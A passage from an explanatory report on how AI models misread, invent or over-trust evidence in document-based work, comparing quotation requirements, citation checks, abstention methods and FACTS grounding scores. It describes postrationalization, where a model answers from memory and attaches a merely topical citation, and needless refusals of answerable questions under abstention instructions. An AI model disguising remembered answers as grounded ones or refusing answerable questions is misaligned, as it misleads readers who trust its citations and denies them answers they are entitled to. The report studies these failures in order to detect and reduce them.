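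Phan and colleagues also tested a program that copies values into a fixed template. It hallucinated events in only 5.2% of cases but left out critical evidence in 22.5%. The template keeps the program from inventing freely but also excludes any fact it has no space for. These figures need some caution because Phan and colleagues also report that 28% of the template's claims lacked support, and they define unsupported claims and hallucinated events in almost the same way.

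A report can score high enough to be accepted and still contain errors. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with 83% of its claims supported, so about one in six is unsupported. The checker also treats the defence software's output as correct, so it can't catch over-reliance on that software.

### Quotations, citations and abstention

These remedies need no special training, and anyone who works with a file can ask for them.

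**Required quotation.** If the model must support each claim with an exact quotation, a program can search the file for each quotation and reject any that isn't there. This catches almost all invented quotations. It doesn't catch real quotations that fail to support the claim, or reveal more important passages that the model left out. In the tests by Elbakian and Carton, models often quoted the right evidence and still made the wrong decision.

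A quotation makes some misreadings easier for a person to spot. Suppose a model writes that Pratt denied lending his badge, and quotes Moss's words: "Pratt never told me he had lent anyone his badge." A reader who sees the two together can notice, without searching the file, that Moss said only that Pratt hadn't mentioned lending it. This helps only if someone reads the quotation and the model quotes enough of the context.

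Asking a model to cite exact details does not ensure that it uses them well. Tamo and colleagues told all their models to cite exact values from the patient's record. They then trained some of the models to imitate selected examples of correct, well-supported diagnoses. After this training, Gemma 3 27B's average grounding score fell from 37.1 to 1.2 on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers conclude that imitation taught the models to cite evidence but not how it bears on a diagnosis.

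As with the legal tools, software can easily confirm that a cited source exists, but a checker that judges whether the source supports the claim can make the same mistakes as the writer.

A citation also doesn't show where an answer came from. Tamo and colleagues describe research on "postrationalization", in which a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that looks relevant. If the passage fully supports the answer, a reader who only wants to verify it loses little. It is harmful when the passage merely shares the topic, because the citation then makes a remembered answer look as if it came from the file. An ordinary citation check can't detect postrationalization, but deleting the passage and asking again can.

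**Abstention.** A model can abstain because an instruction tells it to, or because software blocks a doubtful answer. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the two on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. The software calculates a "support deficit" from three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is how closely three answers to the same question agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The software blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55.

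When two sources contradicted each other and GPT-4o-mini had no instruction to abstain, it picked a side in all ten answers. The software blocked only three of them. The model kept choosing the same source and repeating its words, so its answers looked well supported. If the three measurements are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, for example, the deficit is about 0.54, just low enough to pass. All three can be high when a model trusts the wrong document, so this check is poorly suited to detecting over-trust.

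The instruction to abstain prevented all ten of these errors, but it also made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each refuse one of ten questions that the text did answer. It worked less reliably on the weaker GPT-3.5. On 100 further questions with no supporting text, GPT-3.5 answered 38 despite the instruction, while the software blocked every answer. Combining the two gave the best overall results for GPT-3.5, but for the two GPT-4o models it did no better on the 50 questions than the instruction alone.

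The sample is very small. Abstaining was also the right response to 40 of the 50 questions, so a model that refused everything would score 80%. Needless refusals would matter much more in a file where most questions have answers. The 10% rate found here is based on a single question for each model, so it is too uncertain to predict how many needless refusals there would be in such a file.

### What grounding scores count as an error

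The document-based part of the FACTS tests measures how well models follow a supplied text in longer answers. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a task such as summarizing it or answering a question, and an instruction to use only the document. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to a benchmark newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are no longer a good guide to the best available performance.

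One unsupported claim makes a whole response fail, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of a model's statements are false. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a response with 15 claims would pass about 74% of the time. A response also fails if it is too vague or incomplete to answer the request, which prevents a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing.

Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the claims have support, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Cheng and colleagues compared these judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The published figures imply that people accepted 79% of the responses, while GPT-5 accepted 64% and Gemini 77%. People had accepted about 60% of the responses that GPT-5 rejected and 56% of those that Gemini rejected. The judges also accepted some responses that people had rejected, but on balance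 the scores probably understate how often a person would find a response fully supported.

The score combines fabrication with misreading. An invented quotation, a reversed negation and a true fact from outside the document all count as the same failure. Repeating a false statement from the document doesn't count as a failure.

The choice of tasks also limits what we can learn about investigations from the score. Cheng and colleagues told the request writers to avoid tasks that need expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning or interpretation of an author's intent. Such tasks require a model to weigh evidence and draw conclusions from it, so a model could do well on this test and still overstate the case against Carl Voss.
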